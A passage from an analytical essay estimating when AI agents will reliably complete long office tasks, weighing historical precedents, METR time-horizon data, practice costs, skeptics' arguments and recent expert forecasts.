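The answers span more than eighty years, but some combinations of starting point and wait make more sense than others. The long waits began with narrow demonstrations, so they should be counted from Shakey, and that forecast failed two decades ago. The short waits should be counted from a broad demonstration. AutoGPT showed only that a model could attempt long tasks, so December 2025 is the better start. Adding the short waits to that date gives a range from the end of 2028 to the end of 2036.

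Three cases are too few to give much confidence in that range. If persistence is like a fourth case drawn from the same pool, its wait is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four, from shortest to longest. The chance of reaching the milestone is then 25% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2036.

These odds depend on which precedents are included. Excluding driving, where a mistake can kill someone, leaves two cases and raises the chance by the end of 2032 to two thirds. Counting the robots that stacked blocks in the early 1970s as a broad demonstration of handling objects adds a wait of more than fifty years and raises the chance of missing 2036 from 25% to 40%.

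The choice of milestone matters even more. If the milestone is matching human performance on a benchmark, one could say that models achieved persistence in February 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one human who tried Vending-Bench.

### What practice costs

Machines can practise persistence more easily than the physical skills in Moravec's original paradox. Robot training requires a machine, a room and someone to guide the arm, whereas an agent can practise office work on a simulated computer, and a developer can run thousands of copies overnight. This is a good reason to expect persistence to arrive sooner than the history of those physical skills suggests.

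Digital practice still costs money. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day in October 2026, at customer prices, and agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. If the two figures describe similar researchers, that is about $53 an hour. At that price, 10,000 practice runs of 30 hours each would cost about $16 million. A leading company can afford this for one kind of job, but probably not for every kind of office work.

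Someone also has to build the simulated office and decide what counts as a good result. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training and testing models, so people still do much of this work for agents, as they do for robots.

The advantage shrinks further when the result is hard to check. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, repeats METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks are scored automatically, none involves another agent, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that at work it may be unclear what needs doing, goals can change, and people can disagree about whether the job was done well.

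Organising a conference involves nearly all of this. The venue's manager has to agree to a date, the budget is fixed, and a mistake in the invitations may go unnoticed until the speakers fail to arrive. A developer could simulate the manager, but can't easily tell whether the programme was interesting. Useful practice for jobs like this may be as scarce as it is for household robots, which makes the longer waits more plausible.

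Skills learned from checkable work may still carry over to other work. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's claim that this general-purpose model is much better than earlier ones at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained on. It solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, and on a test with a simulated two-armed robot it beat most systems built specifically for robot control. These are a company's claims about its own product, and results in simulation may not hold in a real kitchen. But if the claims hold up, general training can partly replace robot data, and it might also partly replace practice at organising conferences.

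None of the skills that earlier AI systems mastered helped engineers build their successors, either. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, on easily measured tasks. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the speed-up. If progress stayed twice as fast, a seven-year wait would shrink to three and a half years only if all of it depended on better models. Faster progress would do little to shorten the time businesses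 need to learn which jobs they can trust an agent with.

### The case that the difficulty will last

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, argued in detail in *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, that language models have a lasting limit. He thought they had learned solutions to particular problems and close variants of them, rather than general skills. A model could therefore succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one, even if any person who could do the first could do the second. He argued that genuine agency requires staying on target after a task has grown far more complicated than anything the model has memorised. He thought models were as bad at this as they had been at the time of GPT-3.5, and had only acquired more templates.

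He predicted from this that reinforcement learning would make models reliable in some fixed settings, but wouldn't generalise much beyond work that is easy to verify. He expected models to be useful tools in the 2030s, but not to become agents of broad scope or autonomous engineers ten times as productive as a person. He thought someone would eventually find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s. He also mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, though he thought it might take years.

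FrontierMath lasted a little longer than that. The best models still failed most of its problems at the end of 2025, but by September 2026 they had solved nearly all of even its hardest tier. The forecast overestimated progress, but not by much.

His description of software agents soon became outdated. He wrote that they broke down once a codebase became complex enough, but within a year and a half agents had written Carlini's compiler and ported Bun. They had some human help, but both projects were far more complex than he thought agents could manage. He had also argued that if language models contained any seed of agency, the simplest version of AutoGPT would have brought it out in early 2023. That inference failed because later models needed training that GPT-4 had not received, much as Besiroglu had suggested when he compared agency with reasoning.

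Ruthenis's claim about verification has more support. METR's November update, as reported by Newsroom America, showed a gap between checkable work and judgement, which is roughly what he expected. One would also expect that gap if judgement is merely improving later, and a single round of tests can't distinguish the two explanations.

He made one large exception to his predictions. If AI solved mathematics, he wrote, he didn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest might no longer hold. In 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Settling one problem isn't solving mathematics, but by his own account it should make him less sure of his predictions about the 2030s.

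In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, bases his case on reliability. He points out that METR's best-known chart shows the task length at which models fail half the time. An employer would want a success rate of 95% or 99%, and he says nobody has data at those levels. He also attributes much of the recent gain to code interpreters, checking programs and harnesses, not to larger models. The source of the gain matters less to someone who only wants the job done, but it suggests that progress will be slower in work for which nobody has built such tools.

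Growth may also slow even in software. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, which began as a tiny share of companies' computation, can't keep growing faster than the total. A company that uses 1% of its computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and still have 90% left for everything else, but it can't do so twice more. The same post still gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, so it offers little support for a lasting barrier.

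### Recent forecasts and their results

Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a standing panel about METR's 80% time horizon. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

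| | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median date for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In less than three weeks, the horizon had passed the public's forecast for the whole year and come within 20 minutes of the experts' forecast. By November, Naam put the same model's 80% horizon on METR's chart at 4 hours, above all three median forecasts.

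The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon had to double about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the trend. To reach 8 hours only by the end of 2030, it had to double about every two years. The slowdown may still come, but from 3.1 hours the horizon would reach 8 after only 1.4 more doublings, which would take until about February 2027 even at seven months each.

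Cotra, who works at METR, made the same kind of error. She published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and wrote the following month that her software engineering forecasts already felt "much too conservative".

Forecasts of how much real work AI agents can do have been too high. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimates the length of task that agents can do inside AI companies by more than a hundredfold. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either that scenario or METR's trend would predict. So forecasters could underestimate progress on benchmarks in the same year that they overestimate progress on real work.

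The choice of success rate explains some of this. A rough fit of METR's curve to OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, which is a doubling about every five months. At that pace, agents would complete half of eight-hour tasks by the summer of 2027. This assumes that researchers gave agents similar work in both months.

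An 80% success rate is closer to what the office-job milestone requires, though still too low for work that nobody checks. Naam puts OpenAI's 80% horizon in October at about 16 minutes, so reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings. If each doubling takes 131 days, METR's estimate of the trend since 2023, agents will reach eight hours in the summer of 2028. One doubling a year would put the date in late 2031, and one every two years in 2036. These dates span almost the same years as the forecast from the old skills, but mainly because the assumed speeds differ so much.
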